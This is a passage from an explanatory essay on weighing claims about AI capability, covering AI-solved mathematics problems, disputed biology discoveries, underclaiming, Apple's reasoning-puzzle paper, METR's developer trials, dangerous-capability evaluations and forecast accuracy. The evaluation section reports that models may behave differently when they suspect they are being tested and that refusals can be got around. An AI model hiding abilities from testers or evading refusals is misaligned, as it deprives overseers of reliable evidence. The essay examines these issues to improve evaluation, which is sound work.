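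OpenAI disclosed in October that it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions, which makes the rate of complete success about 6%. They estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If every attempt cost that much, a full solution would cost about $1,700 to $17,000, including the failures. That is still cheap for a problem that professional mathematicians had left open.

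Given these failures, a mathematician who gives the model a problem of her own should expect it to fail too, unless her problem is much easier than the ones OpenAI chose. She also needs to know whether it will admit failure, which wastes a few hours of computing, or produce a plausible but false proof, which can waste weeks of an expert's time. Wood warned in May that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

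Letting outsiders set the problems is a fairer way to measure failure. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes such a test from February, in which specialists posed ten research-level problems. OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten, so readers did not have to guess how many it had left out.

### From solved problems to a general ability

Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea.

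Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample". This only settles a yes-or-no question, but it was a bigger hint than that suggests because almost everyone believed Erdős's conjecture. The second would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and the third to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guessed that the series was fairly short, and that a celebrated human proof of a related theorem would have needed a longer one. Perhaps AI was especially good at problems that need wide knowledge and great patience but few surprising ideas. By the same measure, the rumour that preceded the Navier–Stokes effort was also a small hint, because it suggested that such problems were within reach.

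Wood argued that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one briefly and failed. He warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that people would find hard to explain away.

Gowers won that bet within five months. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, so lucky searches for counterexamples can't explain the rest. The results also span most broad areas of mathematics. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof in the release, "If a human did this, it would be an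 instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

This is strong evidence of a general ability to solve precisely stated mathematical problems, even at a success rate of 6%, but much weaker evidence about work without such a precise goal. A hospital's billing department, for instance, can't send out many versions of a bill and keep the one that turns out to be right.

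### Objections to conduct

Mathematicians had begun organising before most of these results appeared. In June a group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which calls for people to disclose their use of AI and for all papers to be peer reviewed. The mathematician Jim Portegies complained that technology companies often keep key details private (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the declaration, told the news agency AFP that the main AI laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment (The Star, 2026, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*).

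Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that they saw a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematics, which aims at human understanding as well as solved problems. They feared that the "mass production" of AI proofs would endanger the culture that produces this understanding. Tao, who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, was one of the 25.

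The declaration in which 25 Fields medallists condemned the AI companies objects to what the companies do with their models and why, so it isn't evidence that the models are weaker than advertised. Harris's point about investment doesn't cast doubt on a theorem that a computer has checked, either. Tim Santens made a similar distinction in his reaction to the October release, writing that much could be said about the laboratories' behaviour, but that the existence of such models would transform mathematics regardless.

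The sharpest attack on the October release came from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group founded in September. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and denied that it advanced the subject. AHM described the papers as "purporting to contain solutions" but identified no errors in them. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring an independent advisory group, which had said that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

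OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted that same group and drew on its recommendations for releasing the results. Both accounts can be true if the company took the group's advice on how to publish but not on whether to run the tests. OpenAI also promised better citations and clearer writing. In September it argued that it should publish results because the world needs to know how fast AI is progressing. That is a good reason to release results, and a better one to release the prompts and failures with them. Here the objection to conduct is also an objection to the evidence, because outsiders can't judge how much a model did alone if the company keeps those details private.

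### Slower checks in biology

In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. A computer can confirm that a sequence is in a database, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. In early October their function was still unknown, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

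The finding's novelty was also in dispute by then. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

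If Anthropic is right that the two groups worked independently, the Copenhagen finding makes the discovery less original but more likely to be real, because two separate searches reached the same result. If the agents somehow benefited from the Copenhagen work, the agreement isn't independent evidence. Biologists don't yet have a decisive test for this discovery, so they can't set the dispute aside as mathematicians can when they judge whether a proof is correct.

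An advantage of laboratory tests is that researchers can count the failures. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes proteins that general-purpose models designed to bind to chosen targets. Tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If each design had an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tested ten for one target would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. This success rate could therefore be very useful to a researcher who is able to test ten designs.

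Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% doesn't measure what the general-purpose model can do alone. A protein that binds must also be safe and work in the body before it can be a medicine. Readers should therefore discount a claim that AI has "designed a new protein" more than a claim about a checked theorem, and expect to wait longer before they can stop discounting it.

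| Question | Mathematics in 2026 | Biology in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Computers and specialists can settle this, sometimes within a day | Tests showed protein binding; the enzymes' function was unknown weeks after the announcement |
| Is it new? | The main theorems were, but some proofs relied on earlier ideas without proper credit | The Copenhagen account disputes the enzyme system's novelty |
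| How much did people contribute? | Anything from one prompt to days of directing thousands of agents | Disputed for the enzymes; specialised models helped with the proteins |
| How many attempts failed? | About nine in ten problems in October; OpenAI gave no figure in August | About 89% of the protein designs |
| Does it show a general ability? | Yes, for precisely stated problems across most of mathematics | Too early to tell from five protein targets and one enzyme system |

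## Who understates what AI can do?

Academics, journalists and AI companies all sometimes say AI can do less than the evidence supports. Samuel Bowman of New York University named this habit "underclaiming" in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), after noticing it among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He agreed that hype was a real problem, but thought that many colleagues trying to correct it had begun making false claims about what AI couldn't do.

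### Old models and trick questions

One of Bowman's examples concerns SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage of text. In 2017 Jia and Liang published a simple program that altered the passages in ways that fooled the best models of the day but not people. The strongest model they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered test, halving the error. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

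Careful researchers can also understate what AI can do, because finding a model's weaknesses takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None had tested a model released after summer 2019, and five had tested only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model of similar design scored 96%. Researchers usually retest old successes on each new generation of models but seldom retest old failures, so anyone surveying the literature will find the successes of new models alongside the failures of old ones.

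Bowman's next example is the adversarial test set. To build one, people try out questions on a particular model and keep the ones it gets wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting score is almost useless for judging how capable the model is. A model that answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly will score zero on a test made from the other 1%, and a similar model will also do badly. Bowman points out that one could build a test on which a careful person would score zero, because people disagree about some answers. Researchers have nevertheless cited low scores on such tests as evidence that language models ignore the word "not", or understand no language at all.

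Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" requires a link to the world outside language. The argument doesn't predict how well a model will translate a letter or answer a question, but several later papers cited it as if it did.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

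### Why it does harm, and why people do it

Bowman worries most that researchers who understate what AI can do will lose credibility. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants can see for itself whether the software is useful. If researchers say the software understands nothing, the company has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that it is biased. Bowman doesn't show that companies react this way, but it is plausible, and it would work against people who play down AI to limit its use. He also argues that nobody can prepare for the effects of powerful AI without an accurate picture of what AI can already do.

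Some early readers accepted Bowman's examples but doubted that resistance to hype explained them. Academics underclaim even in fields without hype to resist. A researcher with a new method gains by making the existing ones look bad. Saying that AI can't do something and then presenting an AI that can would be an odd way to fight hype. Other authors copy an old description of a result without checking whether it still holds.

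In 2021, Delphi's developers advertised that their model for judging ethical questions was 91% accurate, compared with 52% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which was about chance. But GPT-3 had answered without seeing any examples of the task. With a few examples in its prompt, it scored about 84%.

Academic habit better explains many of the papers Bowman cites, and he conceded that his account was too charitable to some of their authors. Because of this habit, when a paper reports that existing AI can't do something and then offers a remedy, readers should discount the "can't" as they would a developer's praise for its own product.

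### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple reported a limit that seemed to affect even the newest kind of AI, reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

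On easy puzzles, models that didn't write out long working did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the hardest ones. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Telling them the exact procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. The paper suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

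Lawsen (2025) soon disputed this in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. One objection was that the models had run out of space. They could write at most about 64,000 tokens, and each move takes about ten, so a full solution fits for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained why the collapse began at seven or eight. But that limit would hold only if the models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step of their working. Readers pointed out that they didn't, and Lawsen corrected the figure.

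Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some failures. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disk puzzle, which needs 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Running out of space does not explain an error that early.

Another objection exposed a plain error. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

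Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown that she understands calculus. That reply is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but the program would be enough for a customer who just wants the puzzle solved.

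The suddenness of the collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently, it completes *m* moves without a mistake with probability *p*ᵐ:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution if each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
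| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% |

A model could therefore go from solving most puzzles to solving almost none without getting worse at any individual move. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and its performance still collapsed. But a model can make mistakes without randomness. Accumulated mistakes can't fully explain the failures, though, because Claude went wrong in River Crossing after about four moves. The researchers suspect that it had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

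The result still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures when they had to work without tools. The paper acknowledges that its puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", so it overreached in suggesting a fundamental barrier. Anyone who cites the result in late 2026 as a limit of AI in general, after a year in which models proved famous theorems, is making the mistake Bowman described.

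### The developers who were 19% slower

In July 2025 METR published a result that surprised its own researchers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they would be working on. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

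The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the researchers corrected for this. The interval around the 19% runs from 2% to 39%, so the data are consistent with a very small slowdown but not with the large time savings that everyone expected.

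Screen recordings showed that when the programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and the programmers' own expertise. They couldn't determine whether weak elicitation had played a part. They warned that the result didn't show that AI was unhelpful in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

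METR (2025) says it considered emphasising that programmers overestimate their gains from AI, because the evidence for this was stronger and the finding was more likely to hold elsewhere. But it thought this would play down a real effect, so it reported the slowdown and put as much context as it could into the title of its main graph. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing fast, and the result is more credible because it didn't suit their views.

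Coverage soon dropped much of the context. A Reuters story, which The Annapurna Express ran as *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds*, kept some of it in the headline. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work* said in its headline that the tools are "actually slowing developers down", although the article included METR's warning that this was a single snapshot. A post on a Bucknell University page, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, recommended the study to chief executives who were counting on "AI hype" to shrink their workforces.

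A year later, Sina still ran the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which translates as "AI coding cuts developers' efficiency by 19%". The figure is also slightly off, because a developer who takes 19% longer on each task completes 16% fewer tasks per hour (1 − 1/1.19).

By then METR had newer data. In August 2025 it had begun a larger trial, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

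| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25% of her time. If she withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial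 will show a saving of only 17%.

METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven more people away. It had trouble measuring the hours of programmers who ran several agents at once. It concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

People misreported this result in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented it as proof of an 18% boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time.

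Self-reports can't replace a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Their estimate for March 2025, around the time of the first trial, was 1.3, although that trial found a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, but METR suspects that some of the survey answers are too high. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more realistic than others, but they may instead have been too influenced by their employer's well-known slowdown result.

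The best recent evidence points to a real but limited gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, code review held up output because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back. The models have also changed a great deal since METR's first trial. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

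### When a developer says "cannot"

A developer that would face restrictions if its model proved dangerous can get a modest test result without lying. Success at a task proves that the model can do it, but the model may also fail at tasks it can do if the testers don't draw out its full ability.

Suppose the minister from the earlier examples thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking skill. A model without the skill would fail the developer's test 95% of the time. If the testers gave the model poor tools and only one attempt, a dangerous model might also fail 50% of the time. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 in favour of safety, and would raise her belief that the model lacks the skill from 50% to 66%. If the testers worked so hard that a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9.5 and her belief would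 rise to 90%, but the developer could report either result as "The model did not pass."

Weak elicitation has led to large underestimates of what models can do. Meta once ruled out dangerous hacking ability in a model based partly on tests that other researchers later repeated with better methods. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests weren't good evidence of that. Google DeepMind raised its own score on a test of AI research skills from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by counting several attempts instead of one. Counting this way is reasonable when a user can easily tell which attempt worked.

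A developer that claims a model lacks a dangerous ability should have set a threshold before anyone saw the results. Otherwise it can explain away any score. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored too high on one of its biology tests for that test to rule out danger any longer. It didn't repeat this when it reported on Claude 4, and concluded that Sonnet 4, the less capable of the two new models, was below the level of concern.

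The testers should then try as hard as a determined misuser would, with good tools, many attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, stresses that whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share it are separate questions. A refusal shows only that the model won't share the knowledge, and somebody may find a way around the refusal.

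Readers also need to know how people do on the same test. A score of 30% is alarming if professionals score 20%, and much less so if beginners score 60%.

Finally, the score should fall well short of the threshold, because people will find better ways to use the model after its release. Anthropic measured its Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but METR had already achieved 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Still, if the danger threshold had been 0.5, Anthropic's score would have been well below it even though METR's was above it. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so even a well-run test leaves some doubt.

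### Developers' reports in 2025 and 2026

An outside review in 2025 found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's o3 model came close to the maximum score on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why it judged that o3 had not yet reached that point.

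Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Its reported results on hacking were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, but the company didn't say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. The review therefore showed that an outsider couldn't tell from the reports whether any of these models was dangerous.

By 2026 the leading developers were more willing to admit dangerous abilities, at least in hacking. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported the model's skill at writing exploits, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra based on preliminary evidence. They had to show that their safeguards worked, but no longer had to prove that a model couldn't do harm.

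The evidence was weaker on whether AI is speeding up AI research, which matters because a speedup could make every other capability arrive sooner. According to METR, the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Mythos used a Slack poll of 130. Such small surveys would be weak evidence even if people could accurately judge how much AI helps them, and METR's first trial suggests that they can't.

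Anthropic did set a threshold beforehand. It will consider the threshold met when AI capabilities are advancing at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

This wording seems cautious, given METR's November estimate that the pace had doubled and its view that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concludes that the company has already crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but Mowshowitz reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, so the speed-up could also be below the threshold.

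METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but the same redactions would also protect a company that was understating its progress.

### How much hacking ability did Moonshot remove?

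In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot claimed, unusually, that it had deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

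Moonshot's new model scores more than twice as high on hacking as the old one, but a reader who sees only that Moonshot "cut" the model's hacking skills might conclude that it is less dangerous. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The removal took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, which could be a nuisance to an attacker. Moonshot deserves some credit for a figure that shows how little the removal achieved.

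Even 81% may be too low an estimate of what an attacker could get from the model. In November, Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can now train it further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. AISI has warned that the growing hacking skills of such open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The Decoder reported the warning when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3.

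That test shows how uncertain outside estimates can be. CAISI reports that the testers could do only a few hacking tests because of how they had to run Kimi K3, and that the model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. With so few tasks, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points, nearly as large as the reduction Moonshot claims for the new model. To find out whether the removal protects anyone, testers would need to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking material and see how quickly the lost skill comes back.

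## Which sources have been right before?

A reader who can't retrain a model or rerun a test can still compare a source's past predictions with what happened. The minister in the earlier examples had to guess how often a developer would make the same announcement without the capability. If she had a list of the developer's dated predictions with clear outcomes, she could replace part of that guess with a count of how many came true.

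### Scoring a forecast

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Some questions were about the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the median forecasts. A forecast's score is the square of the difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

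| Would OpenAI raise its rating of this risk? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60% | Yes | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| AI acting autonomously | 65% | Yes | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 |

The Brier score is the mean of these squared gaps, here about 0.26. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The median forecast did very slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

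The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only if she states what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists two components of the score. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose developers keep 40 of 100 promises. A forecaster who gives every promise a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A forecaster who can sort them into 50 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 10% chance is equally well calibrated, but scores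 0.15 and is much more useful to a buyer.

### Experts were too low on test scores, and superforecasters lower still

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results that came about:

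| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these forecasts as answers to four yes-or-no questions, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. This scoring is probably too harsh for the three benchmarks, because a forecaster who considers several benchmark results possible can't give any one of them a high probability. The Olympiad question doesn't have this problem, and both groups did worst on it.

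Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a sample of educated members of the public did far worse. But the typical superforecaster or expert was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat the rule either. Extending trends worked well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

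*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The experts have remained too cautious. In late 2025, their median forecast for AI's score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. With so few problems, the standard error is about 12 points, so the conclusion that AI reached the 2030 forecast five years early is less certain than it sounds.

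In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. On that question, at least, superforecasters had become the most optimistic of the three groups.

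Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The expert panel in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was closer, but still gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is therefore 0.81 for the panel's 10% and 0.86 for Todd, who had said 7%.

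The people who answered AI Digest's survey did much better on test scores:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer jobs) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

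The AI Digest forecasters' 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Many readers would have dismissed them as believers in hype, because AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Todd joined the Institute's panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members, and still forecast only 32% for the end of *2026*.

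The forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench, partly because they were too suspicious of developers. Epoch AI found that many of them expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores might bring more scrutiny. Developers did have that incentive, but they published the scores anyway.

### Do economic forecasts err the other way?

One of AI Digest's respondents wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. This is the reverse of a common view, that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how useful it will be.

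The whole group made the same mistake about revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the gap. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

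Later forecasts were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But Todd reports that events in general have moved more slowly than in the scenario, at 70 to 90% of its speed.

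Forecasts of effects other than revenue had different results. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Forecasts of test scores and of economic effects therefore don't always err in opposite directions, because the error depends on which economic effect is being forecast. Revenue can rise as soon as customers pay, even before they know whether the product works. Replacing an employee takes longer, because someone has to reorganise the job and accept responsibility for the machine's mistakes. A forecaster who correctly predicts what a model can do may therefore still be years off about when it will replace an employee.

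### An estimate that AISI revised twice

Britain's AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by how long an expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend as well. Over a year, the November rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the February rate multiplies it by 5.9. A government that planned its defences around the November rate would have prepared for less than half the growth implied by the February one.

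AISI says its fitted curve isn't a prediction, so it would be unfair to give it a Brier score. The estimate of 4.7 months is also less certain than its precision suggests. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but the test has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long a person would take. The two newest models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can't show how far ahead of the trend they are.

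The direction of the revisions is informative too. Someone who makes full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as often as downwards, since otherwise she could predict the direction of her next revision. Two changes in the same direction could easily be chance, but the Institute's expert panel also raised its forecasts of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and its superforecasters raised theirs by more. Anyone whose own estimates keep moving in one direction should consider moving them further at the next revision.

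### Famous predictions by leaders and sceptics

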